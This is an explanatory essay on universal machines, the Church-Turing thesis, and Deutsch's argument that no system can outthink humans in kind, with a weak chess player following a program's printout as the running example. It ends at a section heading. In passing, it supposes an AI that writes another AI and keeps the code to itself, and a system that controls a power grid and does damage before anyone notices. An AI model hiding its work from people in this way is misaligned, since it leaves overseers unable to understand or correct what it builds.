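# Can a universal simulator be outperformed by a system that is smarter than it?

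## Universal machines, simulation and what counts as smarter

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program that any other computer can, given the program and enough time and memory. The English mathematician Alan Turing described the first one in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Apart from their limited memory, laptops and phones are universal machines, and so is a patient person with a pencil and plenty of paper.

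If a person can carry out any program, they can carry out the program of a system much smarter than any person. It is then unclear what the smarter system could do better. The physicist David Deutsch concludes that a system could surpass human minds only in speed and memory, not in kind.

Suppose a weak club player has a complete printout of a chess program that beats every grandmaster, and can follow its instructions without ever making a mistake or getting bored. Can the program still outperform this player?

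### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Turing wanted the simplest device that could follow any such list, and his design is now called a Turing machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as having an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a control unit that is always in one of a finite number of states. Each rule has four entries: the current state, the symbol under the head, the action to take and the next state. An action either writes a 0, a 1 or a blank, or moves the head one cell to the left or right. The machine halts when it has no rule for the current state and symbol, and the string under the head is its output.

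Two rules are enough for a machine that lengthens a row of 1s:

- In state A, on a 1: move right and stay in A.
- In state A, on a blank: write a 1 and go to state B.

If the machine starts at the left end of 111, the head steps right three times, finds a blank, writes a 1 and goes into state B. There is no rule for B, so the machine halts with 1111 on the tape. A chess program is a list of rules like this one, but much longer. It takes a position encoded in 0s and 1s and outputs a move.

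A machine with fixed rules does one job. The step to a universal machine depends on the fact that a list of rules is itself a piece of text. Write each rule in 0s and 1s, string the rules together, and the whole of a machine T becomes a string that fits on another machine's tape. Turing's universal machine U takes this description of T together with an input x. It stores T's rules on one part of its tape and keeps a copy of T's tape on another part. Then it goes round a loop: check which state T would be in and which symbol T would be scanning, find the matching rule, and make the change on the copy. The outcome is

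U(T, x) = T(x), for every machine T and every input x.

If T would run forever on x, so does U. U's rules stay the same for every T because the description contains everything specific to T. U takes several steps to simulate each step of T, so it produces the same output but has a longer running time.

Any system that can do what U does, given as much memory as it needs, is Turing-complete. Bédard's examples include the programming languages Python and C, the typesetting system TeX and the video game Minecraft. A universal simulator is a Turing-complete system that somebody uses to run models of other systems. The chess player at a desk is one. The printout corresponds to T, the position on the board to x, and the player to U.

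Turing would have accepted this picture, since he modelled his 1936 machine on a person, at a time when a "computer" was someone who did calculations for a living. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and eraser, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine" (quoted in *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020). He went on to say that discipline is not enough in itself to produce intelligence, which also requires what he called "initiative". He therefore did not think that being universal machines made people intelligent. In a 1950 remark that the same paper quotes, he wrote that electronic computers do what a human operator could do "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner".

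The chess player with the code also has a close historical precedent. Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program, Turochamp, which played its first game in 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of Turing's life. No computer of the time could run it, so a person worked through the rules by hand.

### The Church–Turing thesis and Deutsch's physical version

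The usual answer to how much U can do is the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines an effective method as one that consists of a finite number of exact instructions and yields its result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error. A person can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

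The Church-Turing thesis has no generally accepted proof. Turing did not expect one, because half of the claim is an informal idea about what people can do by rote. He wrote in 1954 that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The evidence for it is still good, and the philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir review it in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* In 1936, Turing, Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post each gave a definition of computability. The four definitions looked quite different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions. People have looked for a counterexample ever since and found none. Turing also argued directly from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance, alters one at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. A Turing machine can copy each step the clerk takes.

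People often draw conclusions from the Church–Turing thesis that it doesn't support. An effective method, by definition, requires no insight, so the thesis covers only rote work and leaves open whether a Turing machine could reproduce the rest of a mathematician's thinking. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the thesis gives no support to the view that inner computations explain mental capacities, and that this view must be judged as an empirical hypothesis. The thesis also implies nothing about speed.

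The converse matters for the chess player, and it is easy to establish. The rules of a Turing machine are themselves an effective method, so a person can follow them without insight, and the player needs nothing more to run the printout.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable to anyone who can only prepare inputs and measure outputs. It operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule of motion can be written in finite form.

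Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate a classical physical system. The system's states form a continuum, while the machine accepts only as many different inputs as there are whole numbers, so its simulation is always approximate. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It is faster than a classical computer at certain tasks, but on whole numbers it computes exactly the same functions as Turing's machine.

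In the less strict version commonly used today, a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical, with the same status as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, since nobody can try infinitely many programs, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three physical theses of different strengths, which they call modest, bold and super-bold, and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of them holds.

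If it does hold, then for any finite system, including one smarter than any human, some program reproduces its behaviour. This claim says only that the program exists. It gives no method for finding the program and no bound on its length or running time. The chess example avoids this search only because it supplies the code at the start.

### Description length

The description length of an object, a standard measure also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a universal machine print that object.

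Bédard introduces description length with two strings of two million digits each. The first is 01 repeated a million times, and the instruction "print 01 a million times" produces all of it. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the instruction adds a small, fixed number of bits. The second string has no pattern, like the results of two million coin tosses. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string itself can print it, so its description length is about two million bits.

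The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs with fewer than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The length of a string's shortest description depends on which universal machine one uses, but only up to a constant, because a program written for one machine can run on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever the string.

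The chess program's behaviour is also an object of this sort. Suppose the printout is ten million bits long. Those bits determine the program's reply in every legal position, and there are vastly more than ten million legal positions. In that sense the player already has all of the program's moves in compressed form, but description length doesn't measure the time needed to compute them.

### Four meanings of "simulate"

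Writers in this area disagree about what "simulate" means, so the claim that the chess player "can simulate" the program is ambiguous. Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if it matches the original in everything one could measure. Maguire and colleagues use "emulate" only for matching or exceeding a capacity, and "simulate" for an imitation that succeeds up to some finite point. For the chess player, it helps to distinguish four things: emulating the program, predicting it, having its abilities and understanding it.

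Emulating the program means running its code step by step so that every output is the same. The player can do this with care and patience, and needs no skill at chess. Emulation preserves the program's outputs, but not necessarily the way it produces them. Copeland and Shagrir give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update at the same moment, switching on or off by fixed rules. A Turing machine, which changes one cell at a time, can work out each new pattern but cannot go through the same process. Similarly, a player who uses one pencil to work through code written for many processors running in parallel will get the right moves, but much more slowly.

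Predicting a chess program means stating its move, by any method, before it makes the move. Emulation yields a prediction only if it finishes first, and a person emulating the program with a pencil will not finish first unless someone delays the program. A person can also predict a move without the program's code. For example, when the program's king is in check and there is only one legal reply, a beginner can name the next move with certainty.

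Someone who has the program's abilities can score as well as it does on the same task under the same conditions. Owning the code is not enough. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank. As Maguire and colleagues point out, none of AlphaGo's programmers could have hoped to beat Lee, let alone their own program. Having the code and computers to run it on did not make any of them a strong Go player. The programmers and their computers, taken together, do seem to have had the ability, so one has to specify which system is being tested.

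Understanding means knowing why the program's moves are good. A player who has finished an emulation on paper has a correct move, but can explain choosing the knight over the bishop only by saying that the knight's number came out higher. Someone who understood the move could explain it to a pupil and say what would change if a pawn stood one square further back, without redoing the whole calculation. Understanding also doesn't guarantee the ability to find good moves, since a commentator can give a good explanation of a move they would never have found.

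These distinctions matter because people tend to move from the true claim that the player can simulate the program to the harder claim that the player is as good as the program.

### Outperforming, with and without a clock

"Smarter" is about as ambiguous as "simulate", so a modest definition is safest. One system outperforms another if it has a higher average score on a stated task under the same stated limits of time, memory and information. Formally, A outperforms B if S(A; t, m, i) > S(B; t, m, i), where S is a system's average score on the task with time t, memory m and information i. Without these limits, the comparison has no definite answer, as the chess player example will show.

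The definition concerns one task at a time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a single overall score as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, each weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the environment's description length, so simpler environments count more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

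Maguire and colleagues give a short proof that a test score cannot establish what a system will do on every problem. Suppose an examiner asks a black box finitely many questions and decides from the answers that it computes a certain function. A second box could give the same answers as the first except on one question that the examiner did not ask. The examiner would reach the same verdict on the second box and would be wrong. A test score is still evidence about how a system does on problems like the ones in the test. Maguire and colleagues conclude that general intelligence is not worth arguing about, and that philosophers should ask how useful machines are at particular tasks. One can agree that the task must be specified before systems are compared without accepting that whole conclusion.

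Under a tournament clock, with two hours for each side, the player can't run the program by hand in time, even with the printout and any amount of paper. If the program carries out ten billion elementary steps a second and spends ten seconds on a move, that move takes 10¹¹ steps. A person doing one step every second without stopping would need about 3,200 years to work it out. The player therefore has to fall back on club-level chess and loses. The program outperforms the player by a wide margin, although the player is a universal machine and has the program's complete code.

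If there is no clock and the player lives as long as necessary, the player can work through the printout on each turn and play whatever move comes out. The program still runs the same code for the same number of steps per move, but it is now in effect playing against itself. If the program is deterministic, two games with the colours reversed will go exactly alike, and whatever the program wins in one it loses in the other. The match ends level, so the program no longer outperforms the player. The player has not become any better at chess and may still not know why any of the moves were good.

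A smarter system can outperform a universal one when time is limited, but not when it is unlimited, at least if the universal system has the smarter system's code. But unlimited time doesn't help if there is too little paper to hold the intermediate results. Chess is unusual in that enough calculation can make up for not having the code. The rules can cap the length of a game, which makes the number of possible games finite, so a player with no printout but with endless time and paper could trace every continuation to its end and play perfectly, at least as well as the program and perhaps better. In most tasks, calculation can't make up for missing information. Whether a new drug will harm the liver depends on facts about livers, and someone who lacks those facts and can't collect them will still lack them after 3,200 years of calculation.

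## The argument that a universal system cannot be outsmarted

With a printout and no clock, the weak chess player drew level with a program that beats every grandmaster. Deutsch and several other writers think the same goes for any ability that any mind could have. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. A system smarter than any human being is a physical object, so some program reproduces its behaviour.
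2. Human beings with their tools are universal: they can run any program.
3. Human beings can obtain the smarter system's program.
4. Any gap that then remains is a gap in speed and memory, and human beings can add both.
5. Whoever can run a system can do whatever it does, or can understand whatever it understands.

Therefore no system exceeds human beings in kind.

A system would exceed people in kind if it could do or understand something that people could not, however much time and memory they had. The conclusion that no such system can exist is compatible with machines that think a million times faster than people.

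Premises 1 to 4 imply only that people could emulate the smarter system at its own speed. Any conclusion about ability or understanding also requires premise 5, and the two need separate arguments. In a game without a clock, the printout was enough for the chess player to do what the program does, but not to understand it.

### Deutsch's case

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replied that if human brains lack only speed and memory, people can understand these things with the help of computers, just as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. The alternative is that brains lack something no machine could add. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, and he compares it to belief in the supernatural.

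Later in the book he applied this to AI. Since people are already universal explainers, he wrote, "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expected only more automation, which would make the existing kind of human thinking faster and give it more working memory. He concluded that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) argued about this passage with a reader of his blog. He objected that people have many shortcomings here and now, whatever they could do in principle, so nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out robots that can exterminate humanity. He added that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he could not lose at chess to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, because both are universal explainers. The reader correctly replied that Deutsch had never said humanity was safe from robots.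 Häggström's objection counts against the phrase "in every important sense", since a difference in military power would surely be important, but it does not affect the claim about differences in kind. The same discussion includes an estimate by Elliot Temple, a writer who shares Deutsch's view, that an AI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people. One person would lose most contests against 1,000 people, even if none of them were smarter in kind.

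Deutsch explained premises 2 and 4 at more length in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, where he divided his case into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that brains are Turing-complete, so their only limits are speed and memory. Those limits are real, since some route-planning problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it, or the same technology, to think just as fast.

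Some mental abilities might need special hardware, not just more of it. Deutsch considered someone born without the part of the brain responsible for love, or for mathematical insight. He argued that such a part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, and the person who received it could then feel love. This seems right, but somebody would have to know which signals the missing part would have sent. The hardware half of the argument therefore depends on premise 3, that people can obtain the program, although Deutsch presents it as a matter of adding equipment.

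The software half concerns concepts that people might be unable to grasp no matter how much hardware they added. In the interview, Deutsch mostly repeated the hardware argument, that whatever a mind needs to have a concept is a piece of computation, and people can add it.

He stated premise 1 most directly in a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, must be possible because a universal computer can emulate any physical object.

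Deutsch went further in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, telling the psychologist Steven Pinker that no program could be more than an AGI, because no program can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine. This doesn't follow, because a good chess program and a bad one are both subject to that limit, and the good one still wins. Deutsch needs the extra claim that a human-level mind can already think anything that any program could think.

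Deutsch (2019) gives his most compact version of the argument in the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he responds to the worry that machines might one day be to humans as humans are to insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", he concludes, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

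### The LessWrong question

In 2020 a user called alanf made a similar argument on LessWrong, an internet forum read by many people who work on AI safety. The question, *The universality of computation and mind design space*, was a response to an article about the range of possible minds. alanf wrote that someone who wants to know what an AI would do can simulate it on a universal computer, without having to imagine being in its place, and asked how anyone could then hold that people might be unable to understand AIs.

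One user answered that nobody has the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, people cannot predict each other by simulation because they have no complete scan of anyone's brain. Another user pointed out that running a program teaches one little about it. A third asked whether simulating an AGI amounts to building one. If it does, the AGI is a separate mind, smarter than the person who started the simulation.

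alanf defended premise 3 with a dilemma. If people learn how to write AGIs, they will be able to simulate them, and if they never learn, there will be no AGIs to simulate. The weak point is the assumption that whoever makes an AGI must know how to write one. Developers already produce AI systems by training them, without writing or understanding most of what the finished system does. An AI could also write another AI and keep the code to itself.

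The table shows which premises each text contains.

| Text | Premises | Use of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| *The Beginning of Infinity* | 2, 4, 5 | Against Rees's limits on human understanding |
| Essay published by the Oxford Martin School | 1 | To show that AGI is possible |
| Interview with Patel | 1, 2, 4, 5 | To show that people and AGIs have the same range |
| Dialogue hosted by Walker | 1 | To show that no program can be more than an AGI |
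| *Beyond Reward and Punishment* | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Against the comparison with insects |
| Question and comments by alanf | 1 (implied), 2, 3, 4, 5 | To show that people could understand AIs |

Only alanf argues for premise 3. Deutsch told Pinker that a universal machine has almost no built-in knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

### Running any program and explaining anything

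In a LessWrong discussion, alanf argued that Deutsch does not claim people can understand everything because they are Turing-complete. Another commenter had read Deutsch this way, and objected that a person with an endless notebook could calculate an enormous number by rote and learn nothing from it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch allows that there might be "levels of universality between AI and 'universal explainer/constructor'". alanf argued that Deutsch would hardly have needed to discuss such levels if he thought that computational universality made something a universal explainer.

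A system has computational universality if it can run any program someone gives it. It has explanatory universality if it can create and understand any explanation that any other being can. A phone has computational universality, but it has never explained anything. It runs programs that someone else supplies, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanations itself.

Deutsch's remarks to Patel about apes support alanf's reading. Deutsch guessed that one could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons that transferred the program of a human mind. The ape's smaller memory would not matter much, because people use only a little of what they know at any one time. On his view, an ape's brain is good enough hardware, but apes don't create explanations, because they lack the program. So we can't infer that people have the right program just because their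 hardware is good enough.

His reasons for thinking that people do have it are more tentative. He says in the book that humans seem to have acquired all the attributes of a thinking being in a single jump, and that he knows of no good argument for levels in between, so he assumes there are none. This guess is reasonable, but it covers only one species. A being might be able to explain a great deal but not everything, and it would have trouble noticing what it was missing.

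The 2019 essay is harder to reconcile with alanf's reading, because in it Deutsch goes from emulation to thinking in one step. Read charitably, he takes explanatory universality for granted and uses emulation only to show that better hardware would not change anything. Earlier in the essay he gives a separate argument, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Even if this is true, it may not be enough, because two chess players can both work by proposing moves and looking for refutations while one has far better ideas about what to propose. Deutsch would answer that the weaker player can learn those ideas. His case depends mainly on whether that is always so, and results about Turing machines can't settle it.

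### Related arguments

Several other arguments lead to similar conclusions without relying on emulation. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is a universality of learning, meaning a level of ability at which a program can go on improving itself without limit, and whether humans reach it. Being able to build one's equal would not be enough, because a person might build a human-level AI, which builds another human-level AI, and so on forever without improvement.

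Hall found some evidence that no such level exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people might have a similar limit. Early self-improving programs such as Eurisko worked well for a while and then stopped making progress. A fast learner also needs strong built-in assumptions, which make it worse at learning anything that doesn't fit them.

On the other side, Hall pointed to the difference between modern humans and Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger but whose technology barely changed for 100,000 years. He was most persuaded by the history of science. Individual scientists forget, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its most basic ideas, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He concluded that machines may be faster and have more capacity than people but will differ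 from them "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

Unlike Deutsch, Hall thought that the average individual might fall just below the universal level. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. If he is right, some machines and some people exceed most individuals in kind, although no machine exceeds humanity as a whole in this way. The evidence from science is also weaker than he suggested. A few centuries of progress without a visible limit are consistent with there being no limit, but also with there being a distant one.

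Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, makes a broader claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost every process that is not obviously simple carries out computations of equal sophistication. A brain, a turbulent river and some very simple computer programs are all at the same level, and no level is higher. Deutsch thinks that people and AGIs differ from everything else in nature, whereas on Wolfram's principle they have no special place. If the principle is true, a smarter system is no more sophisticated than a brain. But a river is also as sophisticated as a brain and can't play chess, so equivalence in this sense is little help in predicting which system would do better at a task. Wolfram treats likeness to humans as a separate question. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), he wonders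 how many of the computational processes in the universe are close enough to human ones for people to recognise them as an alien species rather than a strange natural source of radio signals.

A more technical argument comes from computability theory. A Turing machine is in some ways a poor model of a mind, because it receives all its input at the start, whereas a mind keeps taking in information and changing. A machine that also receives "advice", an extra string from outside that depends only on how much input the machine has read, can model this. The advice can be something no program could compute, so a machine with advice can do things that no Turing machine can, such as solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. For programs of a given length, the advice is the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs that program and counts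 its steps. Any program of the same length that is still running after that many steps will run forever.

With more advice, a machine can solve more problems, so in theory there are endless levels of ability above the human one. But nobody knows a systematic way to get that advice. Faster computers would not help much, because the longest time a machine can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of its size. The longest-running Turing machine with two symbols and five states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and for six states the number has more than 2,800 digits. If superintelligence means solving problems that people could not solve even in principle, then machines will not achieve it, though they may be much faster and more reliable at solving the problems that people can solve. This point is sound, but it relies on a very demanding definition, under which a machine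 that did a century of medical research in an afternoon would not count as superintelligent.

A recent proposal would replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". The reasoning is that people who predict superintelligence mostly cite faster processing, larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies, none of which is a new way of thinking. On this account, intelligence consists of resolving conflicts under constraints, there are exactly eight ways of doing so, and a better-equipped system uses the same eight. This is close to premise 4 but does not rely on universal machines. It depends on the list being complete, and the main defence of the list is that nobody can say what a ninth way would look like. Even a complete list would not show that the differences within it are small. The proposal is not meant to be reassuring, because a system of ordinary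 intelligence with bad judgement, great speed and control of a power grid could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

### Is every smarter system a program?

Premise 1 depends on the principle from Deutsch's 1985 paper that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Michael Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls it the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle and treats it as an open problem that is very important to both physics and computer science. The principle could turn out to be false. Theorists have invented laws of motion under which a device could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, which no Turing machine could do, but nobody has found such a device in nature.

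Some people have suggested that the brain relies on quantum computation, or on unknown physics beyond quantum theory. Unknown physics might undermine premise 1, but quantum computation would not, because a quantum computer computes the same functions as Turing's machine. In the essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that he and most researchers in the field find both suggestions implausible as explanations of what is special about human brains, though he doesn't give reasons there.

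If brains did rely on uncomputable physics, people would have an advantage over computers, and the worry about smarter machines would shrink. The failure of premise 1 would be worrying only if a machine exploited physics that people can't use. People could then try to build the same device into their own tools. If they succeeded, the same argument would apply to a more powerful kind of universal machine. The AI systems that people actually worry about run on ordinary chips and are already programs, so premise 1 is very safe for them.

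The argument holds only if the program gets the same inputs as the system it simulates. If an AI reads the news every day and runs experiments in a laboratory, a copy that does neither will soon behave differently.

### Can a person run any program?

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) gives premise 2 as the reason some experts regard human-level intelligence as special. He bases it on the Church–Turing thesis and the assumption that people have unlimited time and memory.

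Even with unlimited memory, though, a brain seems to differ importantly from a laptop, because nobody can wipe it and load another program. People may be born with structures for grammar, or for perceiving space, that learning can't remove. As one reply to *The universality of computation and mind design space* pointed out, a person also can't devote the whole brain to an emulation, because most of it is needed to keep the body going.

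A person can run a program without storing it in their brain. Like Turing's universal machine, they need only a small, fixed set of rules, and can keep the program and all the intermediate results on paper. Or they can load the program into a computer, which anyone can wipe and reload. Premise 2 therefore holds despite this objection, as long as it is about people with their tools.

But in this form the premise implies very little about people. Once a computer does the work, the person contributes only the decision to start it. By that standard, a pigeon that has learned to peck the start key also forms a universal system with the laptop. If some inborn structure prevents a brain from forming a certain concept, having a program on paper will not change that. The version of premise 5 about understanding would still need its own defence.

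There is some evidence that people can get around their built-in limits. Hall gives the example of four-dimensional objects, which people can't visualise but can still find ways to represent, manipulate mentally and predict the properties of, and this gets easier with practice. The example shows that people can understand some things they can't picture, though not that they can get around every limit.

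It is also possible that some people are universal explainers and others are not. In one literacy survey, 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level, and many of them could not add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that defective hardware could not be that common, so the difference must lie in software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He mentioned relatives who had never wanted to speak certain languages but learned them quickly when they had to emigrate.

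Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is easy to explain if the differences are in hardware. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait that the twins share, but he could not say which. That is possible, but inherited differences in the brain are the simpler explanation. Such differences would not refute Deutsch, because he accepts that people can differ in speed and memory, and a correlation between test scores doesn't show whether the lower-scoring twins would reach the same answers with more time and paper.

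## The time, memory and accuracy needed to run a smarter system

If Deutsch is right, the only advantages a smarter system can have over people are speed and memory, and people can acquire more of both. The size of these advantages depends on the program, and it is easy to calculate for a present-day language model.

### Running a language model by hand

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The parameters the model uses for a given token are called active. For each token, the computer multiplies every active parameter by another number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token.

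A person who did one operation a second and never slept would take 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 6,300 years, to produce that token. A 500-token answer would take more than three million years. Most people would be even slower, since they can't multiply two four-digit numbers in a second. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they could produce a token every 25 seconds, but each layer of the model needs the results of the layer before, so they would spend most of their time passing results to each other. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second could do the same arithmetic in a fifth of a millisecond.

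The printout would also be unwieldy. At four characters per parameter and 4,000 characters per page, it would fill 100 million pages. Printed on both sides, the stack would be about five kilometres high.

Turing tried something like this on a much smaller scale. In 1952, he played chess against Alick Glennie, a young computer scientist, and chose his moves by working through the rules of a chess program, Turochamp, on paper. The program checked each of its possible moves and each reply, followed any exchange of captures to its end, and then scored the resulting position. By most accounts, Turing needed about half an hour for each move. Glennie, who was not a strong player, won when the program lost its queen on move 29.

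The game went ahead only because Glennie was willing to wait. Turing also seems not to have followed the program exactly. When programmers later rebuilt Turochamp from his published description, their version produced different moves at several points in the game. Most likely, Turing made slips or skipped calculations that looked pointless to him. So Turing, who invented the universal machine, probably failed to emulate a short program of his own.

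### More time solves more problems

A slow simulator can sometimes make up for its lack of speed by finding shortcuts, but not always. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that if one time limit is sufficiently larger than another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit that no program can solve within the smaller one. This result, called the time hierarchy theorem, doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

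The proof is a diagonal argument, meaning that it defeats each machine by doing the opposite of whatever that machine does. Take inputs of length n, and compare a limit of n² steps with a limit of n³. Build a machine D as follows:

- D's input is the description of some machine M, followed by as many blanks as one likes, with a total length of n.
- D emulates M on this same input and stops after n³ steps of its own.
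- If M has answered "yes" by then, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".

D always finishes within about n³ steps. Suppose a faster machine F gives the same answers as D and never needs more than n² steps. When D is given the description of F with enough blanks, emulating F takes somewhat more than n² steps but still fewer than n³, so D finishes the emulation and gives the opposite answer to F. This contradicts the assumption that F and D always agree, so no such F exists.

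The proof depends on how long it takes to emulate another machine. If emulation were extremely slow, D would run out of time before it finished emulating F. Hartmanis and Stearns had a universal machine that roughly squared the running time, so they needed a bigger gap between the two time limits than the one in this example. A year later, Fred Hennie and Stearns found a much faster one, which emulates t steps in about t log t steps.

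Hennie and Stearns had to emulate a machine that may have many tapes, with a head at a different place on each, using a universal machine with only two tapes. If the universal machine moved its own head from one emulated head position to the next, each emulated step could take as many as t steps. So they made it slide the contents of each emulated tape to keep the symbol to be read in the same place. They left gaps in the stored data, in blocks that double in size, so that most slides move only a few symbols. A slide that moves a thousand symbols happens only about once in a thousand steps. Each block size therefore adds about the same amount to the total time, and there are about log t block sizes.

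For the chess move of 10¹¹ steps, log t is about 37, so the universal machine is slower by a factor of 37 times a constant that depends on the machine it emulates. Ordinary computers have even less slowdown because they can jump straight to any cell of their memory. This supports Deutsch's view, because being universal slows a machine very little in itself. Doing the calculation with a pencil is hopeless because a person is about 10¹⁵ times slower than a chip.

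That difference in speed doesn't affect the time hierarchy theorem, which concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer. Multiplying a machine's speed by a constant doesn't change the rate of growth. Given enough time, a person with a pencil can solve the same problems as a chip, but not by the same deadline. At one step a second, a person can do about 10⁹ steps in 32 years, while the chip does 10¹⁵ in a second. If a problem takes n³ steps, the person can handle inputs of length 1,000 in those 32 years, and the chip can handle inputs of length 100,000 in one second. The chip's speed helps much less if the problem takes 2ⁿ steps, because the person can then handle inputs of length about 30 and the chip only about 50.

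### Too little memory

No person or laptop is strictly a universal machine, because Turing's machine has an endless tape and they have finite memory. A system with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If nothing new comes in from outside, it must return to an earlier state after at most that many steps, and from then on it repeats itself, so extra time doesn't help. By the hierarchy theorem for memory, which Stearns, Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965, a machine with sufficiently more memory can solve strictly more problems.

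The usual answer is that people can always fetch more paper, which is true as long as there is more paper and they have enough time to fetch it.

A recent theorem makes the shortage of memory look less serious. Any computation of t steps can use at most about t cells of memory, since a machine can't write on more cells than it has time to visit. From 1975 on, the best general method could cut this only slightly, to about t / log t. Then Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about √(t log t) cells are enough. Ignoring constant factors, the chess move of 10¹¹ steps needs about 2.7 billion cells with the old method and about 1.9 million with the new one. Williams calls the result very surprising, because researchers had believed for decades that nothing like it was possible.

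The method works backwards from the answer. It divides the computation into blocks of b steps each. Working out what happens in one block requires only the results of the previous block and of the few blocks in which the machine last used the same stretches of tape. Each of those blocks depends on a few others, and so on back to the start, so the computation becomes a tree about t/b levels deep. The obvious way to evaluate this tree is to store a result of about b cells for every level, which takes about t cells in total and saves nothing. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to write new results on top of old ones and later undo the change, so that the levels can share the same space. Their method needs about b cells plus a small amount for each level. Williams chose b to balance the two, which brings the total down to roughly the square root of t.

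The method saves memory but takes an astronomical amount of time, because it doesn't store the results of earlier blocks and has to recompute them whenever it needs them. For the chess move, the tree would be about 50,000 levels deep. If each block depended on just two others, the method would visit blocks around 2 to the power of 50,000 times.

So a simulator with little memory and unlimited time can run much larger systems than anyone had thought, but a simulator that is also short of time gains nothing from the theorem. The square root applies only to the working space. The simulator must still be able to read the program and its input, so it still needs the five-kilometre stack of parameters. The proof is for machines that move along their tapes one cell at a time. It extends to computers that can jump around in their memory if the pattern of jumps is easy to work out in advance, but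 Williams doesn't know how to extend it to all such computers.

The theorem also implies that some problems need only n cells of memory but nearly n² steps. One is deciding whether a given machine will halt within a given amount of memory. No amount of extra memory makes this problem much faster to solve, so a simulator with plenty of memory can still run out of time.

### One mistake in a long calculation

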